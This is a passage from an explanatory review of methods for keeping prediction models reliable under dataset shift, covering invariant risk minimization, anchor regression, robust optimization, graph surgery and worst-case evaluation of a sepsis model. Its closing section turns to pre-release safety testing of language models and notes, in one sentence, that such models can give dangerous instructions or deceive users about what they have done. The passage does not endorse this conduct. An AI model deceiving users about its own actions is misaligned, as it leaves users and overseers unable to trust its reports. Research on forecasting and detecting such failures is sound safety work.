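Suppose two hospitals record smoking and weight loss, and one has more smokers. Smoking causes lung cancer, which causes weight loss in the same way at both. The empty subset fails because cancer is more common at the hospital with more smokers, and weight loss alone fails for the same reason. Smoking passes, both alone and together with weight loss. The method returns only smoking because no other variable appears in both passing subsets. It drops weight loss, although weight loss was a stable and useful sign of cancer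 at these two hospitals.

The method returns nothing if the hospitals barely differ, because even the empty subset passes. It also returns nothing if the outcome's own mechanism differs between hospitals, because then no subset passes.

The argument for predicting an outcome from its causes alone is that a model that uses only the direct causes has the lowest worst-case risk over arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs, as Nastl and Hardt explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). This holds only if the data include all the direct causes and the mechanism that produces the outcome stays fixed.

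Testing subsets of inputs makes little sense for images, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 for such data. A network first computes a representation Φ, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and a classifier w then predicts the outcome from Φ. Training solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in each training environment e

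where Rₑ is the risk in environment e. A common illustration is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers have tinted so that colour predicts the label. Suppose the shape of a digit indicates the right label 75% of the time everywhere, while its colour does so 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another. Ordinary training favours colour, which is right 85% of the time on average. But if Φ contains only colour, the best classifier predicts with 90% confidence in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single w is best in both. If Φ contains only shape, the best confidence is 75% in both, and the condition holds. In a deployment environment where colour is right only 10% of the time, the shape model still scores 75%.

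Solving the problem exactly is impractical, so the working version adds a penalty to the loss:

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · f) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero if rescaling one environment's predictions would not improve them. The setting λ controls the penalty's weight.

### How invariance can mislead

A relationship can hold in all the training environments by coincidence. Suppose an outcome Y affects two signs, and the strength of each effect depends on the hospital. The signs are Y and 2Y plus noise at the first hospital, and 2Y and Y plus noise at the second. Their sum is 3Y plus noise at both, so a method that looks for invariant relationships can use it to predict Y. At a third hospital, where both effects have reversed to −Y, the sum is −2Y plus noise, so predictions of Y fall as Y rises. Training data from another hospital, with effects of 3Y and 3Y, would have shown that the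 relationship varies, because the sum there is 6Y plus noise.

Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) analysed this weakness in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their linear setting, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than unstable features, which is a hard condition to meet for images with hundreds of incidental features. They also showed that IRM with nonlinear models can fail badly unless the deployment data resemble the training data, in which case ordinary training would also work.

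Experiments with trained networks are consistent with this. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that many algorithms produced representations that were invariant across the training environments but not across new ones. In other cases, greater invariance across all environments came with poorer representations of the new environments, which limited accuracy.

### Protecting against shifts up to a chosen size

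Anchor regression, by Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues, lets developers choose a point between ordinary regression and full stability. It uses a variable called an anchor, such as the environment, that shifts the averages of other variables. For a linear model with environments as anchors, it minimises

(variance of the errors within environments) + γ · (average squared mean error of an environment)

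This is ordinary regression when γ = 1. A larger γ gives more weight to errors that affect a whole environment. Suppose Model A has a within-environment variance of 9 and mean errors of +1 and −1 in two environments, while Model B has a variance of 11 and no mean error in either. Model A has the better score when γ = 1 (10 versus 11), but Model B does when γ = 4 (11 versus 13).

Setting γ = 4 corresponds to shifts up to twice as large as those in the training data, because doubling A's mean errors to +2 and −2 would raise its error to 13. The guarantee covers shifts in the directions seen in the training environments, but not new kinds of shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that removing the bound entirely produces a fully stable model. In the bike rental test, anchor regression performed only slightly better than ordinary regression.

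Distributionally robust optimization does not need a causal graph or an anchor. Developers define a set U of distributions close to the training distribution and solve

minimise over f: the highest R_Q(f) for any Q in U

A simple choice of U limits how many times more common each kind of patient can become. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.6 on a difficult tenth of patients and 0.1 on the rest, while a second model has a loss of 0.2 on everyone. The first model has the lower average loss, 0.15. But if any group may become four times as common, the difficult tenth could grow to 40% of patients, which would raise the first model's loss to 0.30. Robust optimization would therefore choose the second model. The first model has the lower loss until the difficult group doubles, so the choice depends on the bound, which can't be determined from the training data.

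A variant called group DRO treats each training environment as a group and minimises the highest group loss. The model's loss on any mixture of the groups then cannot exceed that value, but a new hospital may not resemble a mixture of the old ones. Other versions of U also allow small changes to the inputs, which connects the method to adversarial examples.

### Learning the graph from several datasets

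Methods that search for invariance do not tell developers which shifts a model can withstand. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, illustrate this with hospital X-rays. Suppose the training hospitals use different equipment but all take X-rays from front to back. A model that works across these hospitals may also work with new equipment but fail where staff take X-rays from back to front, and its developers would not know this before release.

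I-SPEC learns as much of the causal graph as the data allow, then applies graph surgery to it:

1. The developers pool their datasets and add a variable E that records the environment of each case.
2. An algorithm called FCI tests which variables are independent of one another, given others, and draws the graph that follows from the results. The developers only have to tell it that nothing causes E.
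3. The developers look at which variables E may point to, since these mechanisms seem to have changed between datasets. They then declare which ones the model must withstand.
4. The program searches for surgery formulas that the data determine and that are stable to the declared shifts, and keeps the formula that predicts best on held-out data.

Independence tests often leave several graphs possible. For example, they may not show whether one variable causes another or the two share a hidden common cause. I-SPEC marks the edge between such variables as undecided and accepts a formula only if it is valid in every graph that fits the test results. Subbaswamy and Saria prove that this search includes every stable subset that pruning could find, as it does when the graph is known.

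The proof assumes that the learned graph is right. With limited data, a test may miss a weak link between E and a variable, and the developers would then treat a changing mechanism as fixed. A mechanism that happened to be the same in all the datasets will also have no link to E. However, developers who know that imaging directions vary can declare that shift, which they could not do with IRM.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) requires no record of where one environment ended and the next began, only the order in which the data arrived. A detector tests the hypothesis that the order does not matter, and its score rises if the data drift. The network is trained to predict well while keeping that score low. For example, if a robot's table changes colour slightly during training, the network must represent the scene in a way that hides the change from the detector, which makes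 it less sensitive to colour. The method depends on the training data containing a milder version of the later shift.

### Collecting more varied training data

Developers can also collect data from more places and train in the ordinary way. Colored MNIST shows why this can work. If colour predicts the label correctly 90%, 80% and 20% of the time in three equally large training environments, it is correct only 63% of the time overall. Shape is correct 75% of the time, so an ordinary model follows shape when the two disagree. If colour is instead correct 70% of the time in the third environment, its average is 80%, and the model follows colour.

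*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports an experiment in which the kind of variation in the training environments mattered more than the extra data. Models trained in environments where colour was a good predictor of the label failed where that relationship was reversed. Adding another training environment with the usual relationship left a large gap between the worst and the typical accuracy, but adding one with the reversed relationship made the gap much smaller for all the baseline methods.

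*Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found something similar for models that learn from many tables and then make predictions on a new one. The researchers kept the rows and columns fixed and varied the number of tasks, where each task is to predict one column from some selection of the others. A table with 10 columns allows 5,120 such tasks. Across all the datasets, performance rose from barely better than chance with five tasks to good with tens of thousands. The study tested transfer between different tables, so it doesn't show that these models would still perform well at a different hospital.

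More varied data can also create a new shortcut if the outcome is much more common in some sources than in others, as happened when Zech and colleagues pooled their X-rays. Adding hospitals does not help if a treatment policy that they all share changes.

### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

Before 2020, papers often reported that a new method beat ordinary training, but they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. How the settings are chosen matters a great deal. The best λ for IRM, for example, depends on the deployment environment. Researchers who choose λ using test results from that environment rely on information that developers would not have before deployment.

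Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. When carefully implemented, ordinary training matched or beat the best published results across all the datasets. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

In one set of image results in *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024), the methods differ little in accuracy. Averaged across four held-out environments, ordinary training scored 53.0%, group DRO 52.4% and IRM 50.5%. The eleven specialised methods scored between 50.5% and 54.4%, a range of 3.9 points. When the researchers reran ordinary training themselves, it scored 48.6%, 4.4 points below the earlier figure. A new method could therefore appear better only because it was compared with a weak run of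 ordinary training.

These results are evidence against using IRM by default on image data. The tested algorithms had to find stable features in pixels on their own, so the results do not settle whether a model should rely on known causes.

### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt tested that question on tables of personal data, where each input has a meaning that people can look up. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, with natural differences between the training and test groups. For each task, they consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted the inputs by their likely relation to the outcome:

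- Causal inputs almost certainly affect the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to affect them.
- Arguably causal inputs include the causal ones and others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- Anti-causal inputs are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causal, and obesity as arguably causal because insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure was anti-causal. The number of inputs in each set varied widely:

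| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The main results come from about 42,000 models, with settings chosen using only data from the training environments. Models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, in both the training and the new environments, allowing for statistical error. The accuracy of causal models usually fell at least as much between environments as that of models with all the inputs. It fell less only on hospital mortality, because the causal models did little more than give everyone the most common label, as they did in seven tasks.

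Specialised methods did not help. Eight tasks had enough training environments to test IRM and related algorithms, and none of these algorithms improved on a standard model with the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks with reported results. FCI, the algorithm behind I-SPEC's graphs, identified definite causes in one of 14 tasks. I-SPEC can use a partly decided graph, but these results suggest that many of the graph's edges might stay undecided.

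The comparison with the smallest causal sets is uneven, because five inputs will rarely predict hospital mortality as well as thousands. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, although the one for sepsis leaves out only one input. The researchers also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions all came from predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new environment. That skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so these exceptions do not support using only causal inputs.

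Researchers who favour causal methods report a similar result. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proves that its model has the best worst-case performance if it uses only direct causes, but a version with all the variables did even better in the experiments.

### What the causal features left out

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that Nastl and Hardt's causal inputs were often not stable. They looked at the three tasks where using all inputs, rather than only the causal ones, helped most, and used Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each input's relation to the outcome had changed. Many causal inputs, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome had changed most, while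 for many non-causal inputs it had hardly changed. A model with all the inputs could therefore use more stable information than one restricted to the supposed causes.

They suggest that some of these inputs were not causes, or that an unrecorded factor affected both the input and the outcome. Either would violate the theory's assumptions. Nastl and Hardt accept that their results do not contradict the theory, but argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. The two positions are largely compatible. The reply explains why the causal models performed worse, but it also shows that careful people using published research can fail to identify the stable inputs. Its explanation relies on measured differences between the training and test groups, which a developer would not have before release.

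The dispute also concerns a narrower method than the ones Subbaswamy and Saria propose. Nastl and Hardt's causal sets exclude effects of the outcome, such as symptoms, while graph surgery can keep them, as it kept chest pain in the aspirin example. Nastl and Hardt did not run graph surgery, but their results support keeping such effects, because adding them to the causal sets improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had them. They name two problems where earlier work suggests causal methods are useful: predicting deaths from pneumonia among people outside hospital, where the asthma pattern would mislead an ordinary model, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of records system. They think advocates of causal methods now have to show such benefits on real benchmark datasets.

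### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

A benchmark can show the advantage of a model that relies on stable relationships only if an unstable relationship fails in the test data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If the cows in the new test images also stand on grass, a model that uses this shortcut scores higher than one that ignores the background.

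Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environment also tend to be more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If shortcuts seriously reduced accuracy on the test data, the models that exploited them best should have done worse there. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal relationships in a useful benchmark should reverse or become much weaker in the test data.

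Averages can also hide harmful shifts. Suppose a new model is 15 points more accurate than an old one on 40% of the test cases and 5 points less accurate on the other 60%. Its overall accuracy rises by 3 points, which hides the drop on the larger group. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in widely used benchmarks. They found meaningful subsets, sometimes more than half of the test data, in which models with higher accuracy in the training environment had lower accuracy under shift. A search like this can find some subsets by chance, so the evidence is strongest when the cases in a subset share a recognisable feature that also causes problems in new data.

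This criticism weakens the conclusion that special training is useless, but it does not show that it works. The shifts in Nastl and Hardt's tasks were natural, so harmful reversals may be uncommon in that kind of data. A benchmark built to contain a reversal can show what happens when one occurs, but not how often hospitals or employers will face one. Developers who expect a reversal, as with the asthma patients, have good reason to test for it separately.

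### Modelling the differences between environments

Some researchers now try to model how environments differ instead of removing all the differences. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, consider cases where the environment affects the outcome directly, for example because hospitals use different criteria for pneumonia. No representation of an X-ray can then make the diagnosis independent of the hospital, so the invariant representation that IRM is designed to find does not exist.

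Their model has a shared part and a correction for each environment. For a yes-or-no outcome, it takes the form

log-odds of the outcome = s(X) + γₑ

where s(X) is a score from a neural network, the same everywhere, and γₑ is a number that raises or lowers the risk of everyone in environment e. This γₑ is unrelated to the γ of anchor regression. Training estimates how widely the corrections vary. At a new hospital the correction is unknown, so the model averages its predictions over the possible values. If a patient has a score of 2 and the correction could be +1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, the predicted risk is the average of 97% and 62%, or about 80%. Ignoring the correction would give 88%. The averaging makes the prediction less confident without changing which outcome is more likely.

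In a simulation where environments differed in exactly this way, the method performed almost as well as the best possible predictor. In a harder version, where the environment interacted with an input, it also beat ordinary training, IRM and a related method, but in some settings it was no longer close to optimal. On tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data, it had the highest accuracy of the methods compared.

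They also predicted whether molecules would be active in four laboratory tests, using groups of molecules with different core structures as environments. The table shows average accuracy:

| Laboratory test | Ordinary training | IRM | Model with environment corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 0.810 | 0.862 | 0.908 |
| PCBA-686979 | 0.790 | 0.721 | 0.828 |
| PCBA-504332 | 0.649 | 0.653 | 0.866 |
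| PCBA-686978 | 0.654 | 0.727 | 0.771 |

The new method did best in every comparison, but accuracy is a weak measure when one label is much more common. On the third test, its accuracy was 0.866 with no visible variation between runs, which could happen if it gave nearly every molecule the common label. If that label applied to 86.6% of the molecules, predicting a 13.4% chance of the other label for every molecule would give a mean squared error of 0.116, slightly below the new method's 0.120. The reported scores therefore don't show whether the method could rank active molecules above inactive ones. The results for ordinary training also varied widely between runs, by about 25 points on this test.

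The method makes two assumptions that medical images may violate. The first is that the corrections are independent of the inputs, but Zech and colleagues' network could recognise the hospital from almost any X-ray. The second is that everyone in an environment needs the same correction, so the method cannot represent a symptom whose meaning changes between environments. The method is also designed to perform well on average over new environments, which may not suit a hospital that wants to avoid the worst case.

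In *Beyond Invariance*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) decide separately how to treat each feature that a network has learned. Their program replaces the feature's value with one from similar cases in another environment and measures how much the prediction changes. It discards the feature if the prediction hardly changes, keeps it if the effect is similar across environments, and reduces its weight if the effect varies. Under shift, the method's accuracy was 81.2% on one dataset, compared with 79.7% for the best competing method, and 78.5% on another, compared with 76.8%. The main comparison omits IRM and group DRO, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from treating features selectively.

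### Which method suits which situation

The number of training environments limits which methods developers can use. With only one, they cannot use IRM, group DRO or invariant causal prediction, but they can use robust optimization with a chosen bound or draw a graph. Subbaswamy and Saria also describe a version of I-SPEC for a single dataset. With two or three environments, coincidental invariance is a serious danger for IRM. Invariant causal prediction is safer because it tends to return fewer inputs when there is little to compare, but the resulting model may predict too poorly to be useful. Environment corrections also need a fair number of environments, since three hospitals give only three values for estimating how much hospitals vary.

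The size of the shift decides whether ignoring an unstable relationship is worth the lost accuracy. Machlanski and colleagues ran a small simulation with the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x has a fixed effect and the contribution of the other inputs, r, depends on s. They trained with s = 1. With s still at 1 in the test data, the model with all the inputs won, and with s = −1, the model with x alone won. The formula also gives the point where the advantage changes hands. Assume that x and r are independent, and that both the noise and b·r have a variance of 1. With plenty of training data, the expected squared errors are:

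| Value of s in deployment | Model with all inputs | Model with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (relationship gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (relationship reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Ignoring the unstable relationship improves predictions only if the relationship loses more than half its strength. This threshold would be the same for any strength of b, but it depends on the inputs being independent. For smaller shifts, ordinary training is better, or anchor regression if developers can estimate the size of the shifts from the training environments. If the relationship is likely to reverse, a stable model is better.

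Most of these methods are unsuitable when the target's own mechanism changes, because the same causes, even if all are known, then predict different outcomes in different places. Nastl and Hardt cite research finding that smaller classes improved school results in Tennessee but did much less in California. If hospitals differ only in how readily they diagnose a disease, a model with environment corrections is a reasonable choice. If the meaning of each clinical sign changes, as it may under a new definition of sepsis, developers have to relabel their old records or collect new ones.

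## Testing a model against shifts before release

Whichever training method developers use, they still need to test how well the finished model performs under a shift. They usually do this with data from a second site. They can also rearrange a single dataset to imitate a specific change, such as doctors ordering a blood test more often.

### What a second site can show

External validation tests a finished model on data from a place that did not supply its training data. It requires no causal graph or list of expected shifts, because a second real hospital differs from the first in ways that nobody thought to list. Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia models this way.

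A clear failure at the second site proves that the model does not work everywhere, but a success proves much less. A model that passes at one randomly chosen hospital could still fail at up to 95% of all hospitals, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no failures, testing at three randomly chosen hospitals lowers that limit to 63% and testing at ten lowers it to 26%, but developers need 29 to bring it below 10%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the hospitals that share their records are rarely a random sample.

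Testing a model at a second site also doesn't establish why it fails. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that users can draw only limited conclusions if nobody can fully describe how the datasets differ, or if the datasets are too similar. Developers could look for other datasets that differ in one chosen respect, but this is expensive and sometimes impossible. A lender, for example, cannot ethically force its customers to change their spending habits to test a loan model.

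External validation is a preventive method only if the second site is not the place of use.

### The worst case within one dataset

Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one dataset. A hospital's records contain patients whom doctors tested and similar patients whom they did not. By keeping more of one kind and fewer of the other, an analyst can imitate a hospital with different habits. The user first sorts the variables into three groups:

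- Fixed variables, Z, must keep their present distribution. Age and disease status are examples. (The paper calls these "immutable".)
- Mutable variables, W, may become more or less common among patients with the same fixed variables. An example is whether a doctor ordered a test.
- Dependent variables, V, are all the others, such as the test result. They follow from W and Z in the same way as before.

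This splits the distribution of the data into three factors:

P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z)

The test replaces only the middle factor, P(W | Z). In the example, this means that ordering habits change while the patients and the meaning of a test result stay the same.

The user then chooses what proportion of the data to keep (1 − α in the paper). The method looks for the subsample of that size with the highest expected loss, but it must keep the same proportion of every group of patients who share the same values of the fixed variables. If it keeps half the data, it keeps half of the sick 60-year-olds and half of the healthy ones. Keeping half also means that no kind of case can more than double in frequency, so keeping a smaller proportion allows a larger shift.

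### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a model checks 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have. It relies partly on whether a doctor ordered a test, so it often misses sick patients who had no test ordered and often diagnoses the disease in healthy patients who did.

| Patients | Number | Error rate | Expected errors | Number in the worst half, prevalence fixed | Number in the worst half, no constraint |
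|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 60 | 10% | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Sick, not tested | 40 | 40% | 16 | 40 | 40 |
| Healthy, tested | 90 | 20% | 18 | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, not tested | 810 | 2% | 16.2 | 360 | 310 |

The average error rate is 56.2 in 1,000, or 5.62%. With disease prevalence held fixed, the worst half consists of the 50 sick patients and 450 healthy patients with the highest error rates in each group. The sick patients include all 40 without a test and account for 17 expected errors. The healthy patients include all 90 with a test and account for 25.2. The error rate in this half is 42.2 in 500, or 8.44%.

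In this half of the data, doctors test 20% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, compared with 60% and 10% in the full data. Because the two rates are equal, a test order gives no information about the disease. The subsample represents a hospital that tests patients regardless of whether they are sick, and the model's error rate would be 50% higher there.

Without the constraint, the worst half has a higher error rate, 9.24%, but one patient in five is sick instead of one in ten, so that figure mixes a change in testing with a doubling of the disease rate. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw the same effect with a real diagnostic model. The worst subsample had a very different age distribution from the full data when they let all the inputs vary, but the same one when they let only the test orders vary.

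### Estimating the worst case from real records

In the example, every patient belongs to one of four groups with a known error rate. Real records contain variables such as age and blood pressure, and too few patients share the same values to work out an error rate for each combination. The method therefore estimates the error rates with further models:

1. Divide the evaluation data into several parts, and set one part aside.
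2. On the rest, fit a model μ(W, Z) that predicts the loss from the mutable and fixed variables.
3. Fit a second model, η(Z), that gives a cut-off for each kind of patient. The chosen proportion of those patients has a predicted loss above it.
4. In the part set aside, mark every patient whose predicted loss exceeds the cut-off. These patients belong to the worst subsample.
5. Repeat for each part, then average the following expression over all patients:

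(μ − η)₊ / (1 − α) + η + h · (ℓ − μ) / (1 − α)

Here (μ − η)₊ is the amount by which the predicted loss exceeds the cut-off, or zero if it does not. ℓ is the actual loss, and h is 1 for marked patients and 0 for the others. The last term corrects the estimate for errors in μ.

We can check this with the 1,000 patients. The cut-off for sick patients is 10%, and 40% of them have a predicted loss of 40%, so the first two terms average 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.10)/0.5 + 0.10, or 34%. For healthy patients the cut-off is 2%, and the same calculation gives 5.6%. There is one sick patient for every nine healthy ones, so the weighted average is 8.44%, as before.

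Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, if the two fitted models improve fast enough as data accumulate, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N patients, so four times as many patients would halve it. The proof also gives a confidence interval, which widens quickly for small subsamples and is roughly five times as wide for the worst tenth as for the worst half. Fitted models can also smooth out very high losses in small groups, which makes the estimate too low.

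The test cannot cover situations that are missing from the records. Data from an emergency department do not show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department. Similarly, if doctors tested every patient with a certain symptom, the records include no untested patients with that symptom.

To show the effect of a change in testing policy, the variables held fixed must also include the reasons for the doctors' decisions. Suppose doctors order tests for patients who look pale, but nobody records paleness. A subsample with a larger share of tested patients will then also have a larger share of pale ones, so it represents a sicker population as well as a different testing habit.

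### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, in the role of an outside reviewer such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which funded the work. The method suits a reviewer because it requires only the model's predictions on an evaluation dataset. The records covered 278,947 emergency department encounters over four years at Hospital A, 2.1% of which involved sepsis. The researchers held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and used the rest for training. They fixed age, sex and disease status, and let the ordering of laboratory tests vary.

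Data from 96,574 encounters at Hospital B, in the same network as Hospital A, provided a check on the prediction. The two hospitals' patients were of similar ages, but doctors ordered a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis, for 23% of patients at Hospital B and 11% at Hospital A. In Hospital A's data, the worst subsample had a 23% ordering rate when it contained 39% of the patients. The model's predicted accuracy on that subsample was close to its observed accuracy at Hospital B, which was lower than at Hospital A and well inside the prediction's 95% interval.

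The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison between two similar hospitals. The researchers also needed Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the 39%, and developers may not know that rate before release. The method gives a worst case rather than a prediction for an actual hospital, and a hospital with the same ordering rate could do much better. Sepsis was also more common at Hospital B, at 2.8%, which may have caused part of the fall there.

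Accuracy can also hide missed cases of sepsis because the disease is so rare. A program that never diagnosed it would be right for 97.9% of the patients at Hospital A.

The study compared the ordinary model with one trained by graph surgery to withstand changes in test ordering, and evaluated each on the subsample where it performed worst. The surgery model's advantage grew as the subsamples shrank, but it was statistically significant only when they contained a tenth of the patients or fewer. About 11% of the patients at Hospital A had the lactate test, so the worst tenth could consist almost entirely of tested patients, a much larger change than the difference between the two hospitals.

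The ordinary model was fairly robust without special training. Doubling the ordering rate lowered its accuracy only slightly, even in the worst case, and it remained more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on every subsample. The smaller and worse the subsample, the less test orders had to do with who had sepsis, as in the example of the 1,000 patients. The researchers concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. A reviewer could put that on a warning label, which would be more useful to a hospital than a single accuracy figure.

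### Limiting the size of each change

The hardest choice in this method is what proportion of the data to keep. Doctors can say whether a testing rate of 23% is plausible, but they have no similar way to judge "the worst 39%" of the data. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows that a proportion that looks reasonable can produce an unrealistic scenario. In the paper's simulated hospital, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, but the worst 20% of the data represents a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

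They describe the shift directly instead, as a change in the odds of an event:

log-odds of a test after the shift = log-odds of a test before the shift + δ

The user can set different values of δ for sick and healthy patients, and limits how large the values may be. A value of 0.69 doubles the odds, and −0.69 halves them. The search for the worst case covers only the shifts within this limit. Thams and colleagues call this set of shifts a parametric robustness set.

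The 1,000 patients show the difference between the two approaches:

| Change in testing | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 5.62% |
| Odds halved for everyone | 43% | 5% | 5.37% |
| Odds doubled for everyone | 75% | 18% | 6.50% |
| Odds halved for the sick, doubled for the healthy | 43% | 18% | 7.46% |
| Worst half of the data | 20% | 20% | 8.44% |
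| Worst tenth of the data | 0% | 100% | 22.00% |

If no group's odds can more than double or halve, the worst case is 7.46%. A doctor can judge from the rates in that row whether such a hospital might exist. The worst tenth has an alarming error rate, but no hospital tests only healthy people. The rows for uniform changes show that direction also matters. Less testing slightly reduces the errors here, but in the simulation by Thams and colleagues, a general decrease in testing did more harm than an increase.

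With many variables, checking every combination of changes takes too long. Reweighting the records to imitate each shift also gives unreliable estimates when a few patients receive very large weights. Thams and colleagues therefore measure how steeply the loss rises for small shifts, and how quickly that slope changes, and extrapolate from there:

expected loss after the shift ≈ present loss + slope · δ + ½ · curvature · δ²

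If everyone's odds of being tested double, this predicts an error rate of 6.45% for the 1,000 patients, close to the true 6.50%. If the odds rise eightfold, it predicts 9.99% and the true rate is 10.65%, so the approximation is suited to modest shifts.

The researchers tested the approximation on a program that guesses gender from images of faces. They generated the images so that they could change how often features such as baldness, lipstick and glasses occurred and measure the real effect. The shifts had 31 adjustable values. Within the limit the researchers chose, the approximation found shifts that lowered the program's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A search based on reweighting found less harmful shifts, under which the program's accuracy was 88.9%, but the search estimated it at 82.1%. In one typical case, the harmful shift made baldness more common among older women, from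 4.7% to 10.9%, and less common among men. This suggests that the program had used baldness as a sign that a person was male.

The result still depends on the limit. When the researchers made it four times as large, accuracy fell by an average of 23 points instead of 3.8. They also warn that the test covers only recorded variables. It can simulate a change in how common baldness is in a set of photographs, but not a new camera that changes the look of every image. A good result may create false confidence if the listed shifts leave out an important one.

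Both of these tests are preventive, and like graph surgery they depend on somebody naming the mechanism that may change.

### Language models and rare failures

Unlike a sepsis model, which has a fixed list of inputs and one outcome, a general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, accepts any text, and its developers cannot list everything people will ask of it. It can also fail in many ways, from giving dangerous instructions to deceiving users about what it has done. Researchers cannot realistically sort such an environment into fixed and mutable variables, so they work mostly with samples of requests.

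Tests miss some failures only because a model receives far more requests in use than in testing. Suppose one request in 100,000 leads to a dangerous answer. A test with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a billion requests after release would produce about 10,000 such answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these failures from small tests. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

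One method uses the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that gets a safe answer once may still have a small probability of getting a harmful one. The method estimates this "elicitation probability" for each test request and tracks how the highest value grows as the number of requests increases. If p is the highest value among n requests, then −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

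For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting an unsafe answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance. A developer could then predict the danger even though every answer in the test was safe.

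Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest test requests. When they used 900 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average request. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers a false sense of security.

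The method is preventive, but it does not address dataset shift because it assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. In these experiments, another language model wrote both. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of a complete and useful set of instructions. Real users may also invent kinds of requests that the test sample did not contain.

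### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tested new models on the requests that people actually send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
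3. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and count the familiar kinds.
5. After release, make the same counts on real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 such cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7.

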